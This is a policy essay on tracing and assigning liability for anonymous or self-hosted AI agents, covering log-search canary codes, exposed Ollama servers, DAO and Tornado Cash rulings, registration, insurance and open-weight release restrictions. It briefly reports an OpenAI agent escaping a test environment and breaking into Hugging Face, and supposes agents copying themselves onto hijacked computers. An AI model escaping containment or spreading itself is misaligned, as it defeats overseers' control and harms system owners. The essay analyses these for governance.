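*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster way to use a model host's records. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it. One of the paper's examples is the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer support message. The agent passes the text to its model, so the code ends up in the host's logs. The police then give the host the code and the short period in which the agent read it, and the host searches its logs for the matching account.

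In the matplotlib case, the police could have posted such a code in a GitHub comment that the agent was likely to answer. Because the operator switched between models, they would have had to ask every large host, but one match would have been enough.

A more careful operator could use a second program to reword everything before it reached the model, which would destroy the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and tone in a phone call. If the police vary six features of a conversation, with eight options for each, there are 8⁶, or 262,144, possible combinations. If the host handled 10,000 other sessions in the same period and every combination was equally likely, the police could expect about 0.04 false matches. Real conversations are less evenly spread, so the true figure would be higher, and a match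 should lead to further investigation before anyone loses an account.

In tests by Chocron and colleagues, the simple codes worked almost perfectly on real agents whose operators did not try to evade them. But the method requires a model host that keeps logs, and the paper explicitly excludes agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own hardware. If MJ Rathbun's operator had run an open-weight model at home, only GitHub and the internet provider would have been left to help trace them.

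Even a hosted agent can be hard to trace without such a method. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face saw the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

### Model servers open to strangers

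An anonymous operator can also use somebody else's self-hosted model. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to requests from the internet, often without a password. A stranger can then use the model for free, and the server's owner has no account or payment record that would identify the stranger.

*Silent Brothers* reports the largest detailed count. SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys looked for Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. That total includes every server seen during the period, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared persistently and accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of all the servers advertised that their models could call tools, which an agent needs to act.

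A count for a single day was far lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 servers in September 2025. It removed those that offered suspiciously many services at once, because they could be decoys that security companies set up to study attackers, and 10,600 remained. Censys then asked each server two harmless questions, such as what its purpose was, and only 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have been too slow.

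*Ollama CVE-2026-7482 Guide* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company Cyera put the number of exposed servers at roughly 300,000. The guide gives no method for this figure, which is hard to compare with the others.

These numbers don't measure how many people run models at home or how many anonymous agents exist. A scan misses every server whose owner left Ollama on its default setting. It may also count one home computer several times if the internet provider changes its address. An exposed server may also have no agent connected to it.

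SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That description somewhat overstates the difficulty of identifying an operator, because an address on an unclassified network still belongs to a provider, which may know its customer. The bigger problem is that the customer may have had nothing to do with what a stranger did on the server.

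### Control shared by many people

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people use digital tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software. The software is usually a set of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers.

Ooki DAO ran a trading service that a company called bZeroX had started. In 2021 the company handed control to the token holders, and one of its founders suggested that this would leave the company unable to comply if regulators asked it to. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform.

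The CFTC argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who join together for a common purpose without forming a company. Under its theory, quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, a token holder joined the group by voting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the DAO was an association that could be sued. The CFTC had delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum, and Judge Orrick also ordered the agency to serve the two founders, who held tokens.

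Nobody appeared to defend the Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and risked personal liability. Because nobody responded, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023).

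Ooki DAO had to pay more than $640,000 and stop doing business in the United States. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that the order also required American web hosts and domain registrars to take down its website. Those companies could comply without knowing who the members were, but they couldn't remove the smart contracts from the blockchain.

The default judgment is weak precedent because nobody fully argued the other side, although outside groups had filed briefs against the CFTC's theory. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger also dissented. She objected that the theory made people liable for voting even on a harmless question, while a large investor who never voted escaped liability.

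The ruling would fit an AI agent that a group runs. Suppose 400 people pay for a server and vote each week on what their agent should do. If the agent defrauds someone, a court could treat the voters as an association and order the server company to stop the agent while the victim looks for members who can pay.

It would not fit the people in the example release. The lab, the volunteer and the repository each contributed to the model that the person at home runs, but they never agreed to run it together. Although their contributions make it harder to say who caused an injury, they do not make the contributors members of any group.

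### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash, another set of smart contracts, makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. Users pay into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so observers cannot match deposits with withdrawals. In 2020 the developers made it permanently impossible for anyone, including themselves, to change or delete the main pools. North Korean hackers were among those who used them.

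The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from using it. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The sanctions statute let the government block foreign "property", and the court held that property must be something a person can own. It reasoned that nobody could own the unchangeable pools because nobody could stop others from using them. The court also rejected arguments that the pools were contracts or services, and left it to Congress to update the statute.

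The ruling did not cover smart contracts that somebody could still change, or protect the people who had built the service. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025, but prosecutors continued their criminal case against Roman Storm, one of its three founders.

On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions (Willkie, *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted*, 2025). Because the jury did not acquit him on those two counts, prosecutors could seek a second trial on them, and they asked for one in March 2026. Storm was then trying to get his conviction thrown out.

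Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case relied on more than the code. According to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, they also presented evidence that the founders paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million, and that one of them, Storm, knew criminals were using it. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers and operators of crypto mixing services to find out whether they need a licence.

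A lab that only publishes weights looks quite unlike Storm, but a developer who gives away an agent program, pays for its servers, advertises it to fraudsters and takes a share of the proceeds looks much more like him. The comparison is limited because his conviction concerned a licensing law for businesses that move money, and no similar licence exists for running an AI agent.

#### Why an agent differs from a smart contract

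*Van Loon* applies less well to AI agents than it first appears. Thousands of computers run every contract on a large blockchain, so switching off one computer doesn't stop the contract. An agent runs on particular machines, and somebody owns them and pays for their electricity. If the agent uses a hosted model, somebody also pays the host. A server is property in the ordinary sense, so a government can seize it or order its owner to disconnect it.

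An operator could give an agent cryptocurrency, let it rent its own server, and then throw away the passwords so that the operator no longer had access. The server company could still switch the machine off. If the agent copied itself to hijacked computers, each owner could do the same, but somebody would have to tell them their computers had been hijacked, and new copies might appear faster than owners removed old ones.

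The hardware supplier is therefore the right party to ask to stop an agent, but often not the one to ask for compensation. A server company that unknowingly rented a machine to a fraudulent agent has not been careless, and neither has the owner of a hijacked laptop who kept it reasonably secure. The person who started the agent and abandoned it can still be liable under general negligence rules. So today, an agent that nobody controls usually still has an operator, but nobody can identify who it is.

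### Proposed remedies

#### Registration and identifiers

Shambaugh has called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and their ownership traceable, and require platforms to enforce both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that workshop participants warned of a "traceability crisis", because online services assume that an identifiable human is behind each action.

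A register could work like the one for cars. The operator would give their name to a public body and receive a number, which the agent would show to every site it used. Outsiders would see only the number, and a court could order the release of the name. MJ Rathbun's operator might have complied, since the agent openly presented itself as an AI. Shambaugh could then have contacted the operator on the first day.

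The strongest objection is that fraudsters would not register, and an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person. To catch it, a website would have to make every visitor prove they were human or identify themselves. That would end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it, such as those asking about an illness or criticising an employer. Registration therefore makes most sense for agents whose operators are careless but law-abiding. The log search proposed by Chocron and colleagues requires nothing from ordinary visitors, but it does not work for self-hosted models.

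#### A presumption against the owner

A legislature could instead presume that whoever owns the account or device is responsible for what an agent does with it. In many countries, the owner of a speeding car similarly gets the fine unless they name another driver. France's duty to secure an internet connection against file sharing had a similar purpose.

Such a presumption would help a victim who cannot prove which member of a household operated an agent, but only if the victim has already traced the agent to that household.

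The exposed Ollama servers are the best argument against presuming that the owner is responsible. A car owner usually knows who borrowed the car, but the owner of an exposed server may not know that strangers are using it. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send harmful traffic through home connections, which other services tend to trust. The owner would then have to prove that someone else was responsible, probably without any logs.

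Letting owners rebut the presumption with evidence of a break-in would help those who can afford an expert. A fairer rule would make owners liable only for harm they would have prevented by taking basic precautions, such as setting a password. American criminal courts could not use a binding presumption, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime.

#### Compulsory insurance

*Liability for Distributed AI*, a 1990s article by the lawyer Curtis Karnow, proposed a "Turing Registry" for intelligent programs. Developers or users would pay to have a program certified, at a price based on its risk, and the registry would compensate anyone the program harmed. The injured person would not have to prove which program or programmer was the legal cause. This is attractive when agents work together, because determining what each one contributed to the harm could cost more than the damage.

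But an anonymous operator has no reason to buy insurance. Countries with compulsory car insurance deal with the same problem through a fund for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, which insured drivers pay for. Suppose 100,000 insured agents cause €5 million of harm a year, so each operator pays €50 before the insurer's own costs. If insured operators also have to cover €20 million of harm from untraceable agents, the price rises to €250. Some honest operators would then stop paying, and the price would rise again for the rest.

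Insurers would also have trouble setting premiums, because an agent's past behavior may predict its future behavior less well than a driver's record predicts next year's driving. The operator of an OpenClaw agent can replace its model in a minute, and the agent may rewrite the file that defines its personality.

#### Legal personality

The law could also treat an agent as a person that can own money and be sued, much as it treats a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not propose such a status. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it.

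If an AI agent had legal personality, a victim could sue it when no human can be found, but a judgment is worthless against an agent that owns nothing. An operator could give the agent $100, let it take large risks and keep the profits, leaving the victim only the $100. Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of capital, but operators who ignore other rules could ignore that one too. A company can also have no assets, but it normally has registered directors or members whom a court can question.

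Under shipping law, someone with a claim over a ship can sue the ship itself, and a court can hold it until the owner appears or sell it to pay the debt. A court could similarly freeze an agent's accounts and cryptocurrency without deciding that software is a person. Shipowners come forward because ships are expensive and hard to replace. The operator of a self-hosted agent has less reason to do so if the account is empty, since they can abandon it and start another copy of the agent the same afternoon.

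## Which other companies can be made to carry the duty?

People who run a model on their own computer still depend on other companies for a place to download the weights, an operating system, hardware and, for the largest models, rented servers. These companies are much easier to find than MJ Rathbun's operator was. Whether a legislature gains anything by giving them duties depends mostly on Kraakman's reliability condition, because a user refused by one company may go to another.

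| Company | What it can see | What it can block | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The files, their descriptions and the addresses that download them | New downloads | Another repository or a friend's copy |
| App store | Which apps people install | New installations and updates | A program from a website |
| Operating-system maker | Potentially every program and file | Programs and files it recognises | A free system such as Linux |
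| Device maker | The instructions its hardware receives | Uses it can recognise from them | Altered control software or older hardware |
| Cloud company | Its customer, the payments and the amount of computing | The whole account | A smaller model at home |

### Model repositories

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act already requires repositories, like any company that stores files for its users, to give the public a way to report illegal content. If a clear report makes the company aware of such content, it must act promptly or risk becoming liable for it. But the Act forbids governments from making these companies search everything their users upload.

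A report about a model built to undress people in photos would give the repository a good reason to remove the model. The repository would find it harder to act on a report that the volunteer's medical model omits allergies, because giving away a faulty model isn't necessarily illegal.

In the United States, a company's duties depend on the type of harm. Under copyright law, a repository can avoid damages by removing a file after the copyright owner complains. The uploader can object, and the repository must then restore the file within 14 working days unless the owner sues. But to object, the uploader has to give a name and address, which the pseudonymous volunteer might not want to do. Another federal law requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent. It does not cover the model that made the image.

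#### California's AB 853

California will soon make repositories responsible for some of the models they distribute. AB 853, passed in 2025, applies to any website or app that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights, even for free, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The law calls these sites "hosting platforms", even if they don't run any models.

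From 1 January 2027, such a platform must not knowingly offer a system that fails to label its output as California's AI Transparency Act requires. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the system must provide a visible label if the user wants one. It must also add a hidden label that is very hard to remove, as far as that is technically feasible. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. The legislature revised the labelling rules in September 2026 through SB 1000, so the requirements for a compliant system may have changed since AB 853 passed.

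The word "knowingly" greatly limits the duty. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and cannot generate pictures with each one to check for a label, so it will probably wait for complaints, as it does under European law. A complaint about the volunteer's image model would be easy to check if the model's page advertised unlabelled pictures.

A weights file published without a program is a harder case, because the repository can't tell whether the program a user chooses will add a label. If a court treated every such file as a system that fails to label its output, repositories would have to remove most image models. But the volunteer could avoid the rule by publishing only the weights if courts never treated these files that way.

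#### What removal achieves

Taking down a popular model has seldom made it unavailable. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers the weights of its first Llama model, someone leaked them through a file-sharing network. Meta got GitHub to take down a tool for downloading them, but the files kept circulating. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other users already had the model, and one of their copies soon became the usual source.

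Civitai, a repository for image models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. The payment companies changed one repository's policy within weeks, faster than most courts act, but they mainly moved the models elsewhere.

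These cases don't show how many people gave up looking. The best evidence on that comes from a study of British court orders to block piracy websites, co-written by Danaher and Smith. When internet providers blocked one large site in 2012, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites, but when they blocked 19 sites in 2013, people used legal services more. Repositories would therefore probably achieve more by removing a model together than by acting one at a time.

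Repositories could help each other block a model by sharing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Every exact copy has the same hash, so a second repository could reject an upload without examining the model. But changing a single weight or quantizing the model produces a different hash. A shared list would stop people who re-upload the same file without much thought, and they may well be the majority.

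### App stores

An app store can remove an AI service from most phones in a country within a day. On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The two Chinese companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

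DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier under the MIT licence. Italians could still download them from Hugging Face, along with smaller versions that run on an ordinary computer. The order did not cover these copies, but they also did not raise the authority's concern about data going to China, because an offline copy sends no data.

In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried another approach and reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. This shifted the decision to two companies that do respond to European authorities, but the method works only if there is an app to report.

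App stores have much less influence over self-hosting. People usually get programs such as Ollama and LM Studio from a website. A phone app for local models may come from a store, but it can download the weights from a repository after installation, so the store never examines them. Removing an app from a store also leaves installed copies in place. When South Korea had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February 2025, existing users could keep using it.

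### Operating systems

Every program on a computer runs through its operating system, so Microsoft and Apple have more power over a home computer than a repository does. Both already use that power to find and delete known malware, and they could search for forbidden models in a similar way. Such searches would raise all the objections to scanning private computers. California has given operating-system makers a much milder duty, and even that caused trouble for software with no company behind it.

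#### The Digital Age Assurance Act

Governor Newsom approved AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *AB-1043 Age verification signals*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, an operating system must ask for the user's age during account setup and tell apps which age group the user belongs to. *Age verification signals* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists four groups: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adults. The app does not learn who the user is, and parents can enter a child's age.

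Nobody has to show an identity document, but EFF (2026) expects fines of up to $7,500 per affected child to push companies to demand one.

The Act works for a product like Windows or the iPhone's iOS, which has one company in charge and an account for each user. But it defined a provider much more broadly, as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a general-purpose device, according to Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems*. That includes Linux, which comes in hundreds of versions, many made by volunteers.

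Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that such projects may have no central user accounts. They would have had to redesign their software to meet a duty written for others. The Act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed some code to an operating system or app. Open-source organisations warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in California.

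#### The open-source exception

Assembly member Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, introduced a bill in February 2026 to amend it. According to EFF, a change made before the Assembly's first vote in May excludes from the definition anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". The legislature also dropped a plan to extend the age rules to browsers and websites.

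The amending bill, AB 1856, passed the Senate by 39 votes to none, CyberInsider reports. LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026) records that the Assembly agreed to the final version on 27 August by 69 votes to none. The bill had not yet reached Governor Newsom on 31 August. Under California's constitution, it became law unless he vetoed it by 30 September. If he did veto it, the original definition applies to Linux volunteers from January.

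Colorado adopted a similar exception in its own age-attestation legislation, according to Slater. Slater draws a general rule from the two states that duties should match what someone knows and controls, and that developers should not have to monitor everything others do with their software. This is close to Buytaert's principle for AI and has the same weakness, because the user has control of a computer running Linux.

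The exception may also cover too much. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it excludes an entity that distributes a qualifying operating system "or application". Microsoft and Google both release some open-source programs, so they could argue that they are not providers even for Windows and Android. A judge would probably resist a reading that left the Act with hardly anyone to regulate, but no court has ruled on the question. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by exempting the open model or system rather than the company that publishes it.

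A legislature that copied the wording would also give AI models a generous exemption. The wording does not mention restrictions on use, so Meta's Llama licence might qualify, although the European Commission would reject that licence.

The rule works unevenly for self-hosted AI. A chatbot app on a child's Windows laptop can receive the age signal and switch on stricter filters. The same app on Linux may get no signal, and a child who loads the weights with a few lines of Python isn't using anyone's app. The rule can still be worth having, because most children won't load the weights themselves.

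#### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's product security law, gives some open-source organisations light duties instead of exempting them completely. It largely excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, as Slater notes. The light duties apply to "stewards", organisations that fall between volunteers and companies and give lasting support to free software that businesses use. The foundations behind Linux and the Apache web server are typical examples. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

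| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward | Volunteer outside commercial activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the product to be secure and assess it before sale | Yes | No | No |
| Repair security flaws throughout a support period | Yes | No | No |
| Have a written security policy | As part of its wider duties | Yes | No |
| Cooperate with authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Yes | As far as it takes part in development | No |
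| Pay administrative fines under the Act | Yes | No | No |

Under the Act, as under the Product Liability Directive, a company that builds free software into its own product is the manufacturer of the whole product. The Act also requires the company to check the parts it uses. According to the Act's preamble, storing software in an open repository doesn't by itself amount to supplying it on the market, so a repository is not a distributor merely because it offers a download.

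A nonprofit that maintains a popular program for running local models could be a steward. It could announce a security flaw and publish a fix without knowing who uses the program. It is doubtful that the regime covers an organisation that supports only model weights, because the Act defines software as computer code. The bigger limit is that stewards are meant to deal with flaws that let attackers into a computer, and a model that writes convincing threats may have no such flaw.

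It is sensible not to fine an organisation that gives its work away, since fines might lead it to stop. But without them, the steward's main reasons to carry out its duties are goodwill and its reputation.

### Devices that refuse a job

Several American states have considered bills that would build compliance with the duty into 3D printers. These printers raise much the same difficulty as self-hosted models, because someone downloads a file and uses it at home, and the file's author has no further part in what happens.

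New York's 2026–27 budget bill would have required 3D printers to check every file with a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" and refuse to print anything shaped like a gun part. Techdirt's *California's 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* says Washington State's HB 2321 had similar problems for open-source software.

California's AB 2047 began as the strictest of them. The spring version, which EFF analysed, would have required the state's Department of Justice to set technical standards, approve detection programs and keep a database of banned designs. Shops could have sold only printers on an official list. The bill would also have made it a crime for owners to disable the detection program, in effect banning them from installing open-source control software.

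Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argued that the state has to stop printed guns "at the source" because they have no serial number or paper trail (quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package*, 2026). She describes the problem fairly. New Jersey had punished the people who distribute the files, but nobody can trace every copy, and the printer is the one thing every user needs.

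The objections are mostly about whether a printer can recognise a gun. It receives only a shape or a list of movements, and many gun parts are simple tubes, blocks and springs. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, which looks a bit like a pistol. Blocking the drill would frustrate an innocent person, but if the printer allows it, designers will make their guns look like drills. EFF also warns that constant checks against a database could send people's designs to a company's servers, and that a government could later add other shapes to the database, such as copyrighted ones.

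Lawmakers responded to these objections by postponing the question. Late amendments to AB 2047, California's 3D printer bill, added a waiting period until 1 July 2027, and the bill passed the Senate 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18 (Stevenson, *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor’s Decision*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 26 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence*, 2026). The printer rules now depend on ASTM, a private standards body, to define how detection could work.

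Stevenson is certain that ASTM will never manage it and calls the law "effectively neutered". That may be too confident, because ASTM could settle for a standard that covers known gun files but not disguised ones. Such a standard would catch careless people, and people would argue again over whether that is worthwhile.

#### Could a graphics card refuse to run a model?

NVIDIA once tried something similar with its own products. In February 2021 it began selling the RTX 3060, a graphics card that slowed itself to about half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released driver software that removed the limit. In May 2022 a mining company released a program that restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards.

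Mining was easy to target because every miner of that currency runs the same calculation. A graphics card running a language model multiplies large tables of numbers in the same way whether the user wants a summary of a letter or a threat to a neighbour. The card could compare the model's weights with a list of banned files, but that again fails after a small change to the weights. A maker could let its cards run only approved models, but then the volunteer couldn't run a new version until somebody had approved it, and the restriction wouldn't affect cards that people already own.

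### Computing power

Chips are easier for governments to control than files. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

On 19 November 2026, in the document that also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, § 744.24. Morrison Foerster explain that a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer these chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Previously, Chinese labs could use American chips abroad without importing them.

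The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings.

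The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese lab, that change of use can also require a licence. Data centres that were already serving such labs have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

None of this affects people who run models at home. The RTX 4090, a top home graphics card of recent years, scores about 5,300, so reaching the threshold would take more than 2,200 of them. More importantly, the rule concerns chips that serve particular companies, and someone who runs a Chinese model on their own computer is not providing computing power to anyone in China.

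Running a model also takes very little computing compared with training it. The lab's model of 30 billion weights took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Processing one word fragment takes about two operations per weight, so a letter and its summary, totalling 1,000 fragments, take about 2 × 30 billion × 1,000, or 6 × 10¹³ operations. The clinic could summarise 50 billion letters before it used as much computing as the training did. Controls on chips can slow the training of the next model, but they have almost no effect on the use of a model that is already public.

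The largest models are a partial exception. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in 2025, has a trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they fill 500 gigabytes, which would take 21 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. A hobbyist can run such a model slowly from ordinary memory, but most people would rent a server. The cloud company then knows who is paying and can close the account, much like a hosting operator. But it usually doesn't look at what its customers' programs are doing, which is partly why businesses choose it.

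### Restricting open-weight release itself

All these companies become involved after the lab has published the model, so some people want the law to stop certain models from being published at all. The dispute intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures placed K3 within one generation of the best American models. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July.

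#### The security case

The first argument for a restriction is that publication is permanent. Özcan and colleagues add that safety practices vary widely among developers and countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a lab may publish an advanced model. They propose tiers that would allow a lab to release a model more openly as it provided stronger evidence of the model's safety. A lab might first give access to a few researchers, then offer a hosted version, and publish the weights only if testing found no serious danger. The lab could still reverse a mistake made before it published the weights.

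The Tech Policy Press article that called for risk reviews argues that an American ban on a model can reach both platforms like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon. Critics say criminals would get the weights anyway, but the article argues that they would need such a platform to obtain a banned model, or such a cloud company to run it. It also notes that governments still ban guns and copyright infringement, although some people ignore the law.

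The reply is strongest for a model as large as Kimi K2. It is much weaker for one with 30 billion weights, which at four bits each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single good graphics card or a memory stick. Copyright is a discouraging precedent too, because the record companies' lawsuits did little to make songs harder to find. But a ban could be useful even if people could still obtain the model. If it delayed most attackers by six months, software companies could use that time to repair the flaws the model could find.

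#### Competition and control

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argue that start-ups and hospitals can build on an open model without paying for the most expensive hosted ones, and that competition among many developers keeps prices down. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions". More than 250 organisations eventually signed. ComplexDiscovery noted that OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within a day. Amazon is on the later list, but Anthropic is not.

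Many signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. This doesn't make the letter wrong, and the signatories acknowledge in it that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

The letter also argues on security grounds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since closed models refused to analyse attack code. A hosting operator could meet part of the need by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version, but somebody would have to decide whom to trust, and a small clinic's IT contractor might not qualify.

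In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) describes the dispute as less about what AI can do than about who may build, copy and distribute it. That is a fair warning about motives, because a company that sells hosted models would gain from a ban on free ones. But it doesn't address a model that really can help someone attack a power station.

#### Sovereignty

An organisation that holds a model's weights cannot lose access because a company raises its price or a government orders the model switched off. Losing access became a practical concern for foreign customers in June 2026, when the United States had two of Anthropic's models switched off. A French hospital running an open-weight model on its own server would not have been affected.

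Sharma complicates that argument by comparing China's free models to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications, where customers came to depend on the company. A lab can give away a model's weights and then sell related services. The hospital keeps its old model whatever happens, but it may depend on Moonshot or Alibaba for the next one.

#### Foreign supply

An American ban on publishing model weights would not remove Chinese ones, so Congress might also want to ban the use of Chinese models. That would be harder to enforce, and Brookings argues that it would also invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares such a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Just Security similarly argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when developers worldwide build on each other's open releases.

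This argument assumes that China will keep publishing its best models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. It also said Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese policy under which labs could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

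That is close to the tiers Özcan and colleagues propose, though Beijing's motive may be keeping an advantage more than safety. China also has good reasons to keep publishing. Cheung and Wang explain that open releases help make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to design for.

If both governments held back their most dangerous models, an American restriction would achieve much more, because a banned user would have fewer alternatives. Labs in other countries could still publish, but few can afford to train a model at that level. Neither government could withdraw Kimi K3, which anyone has been able to download since July.
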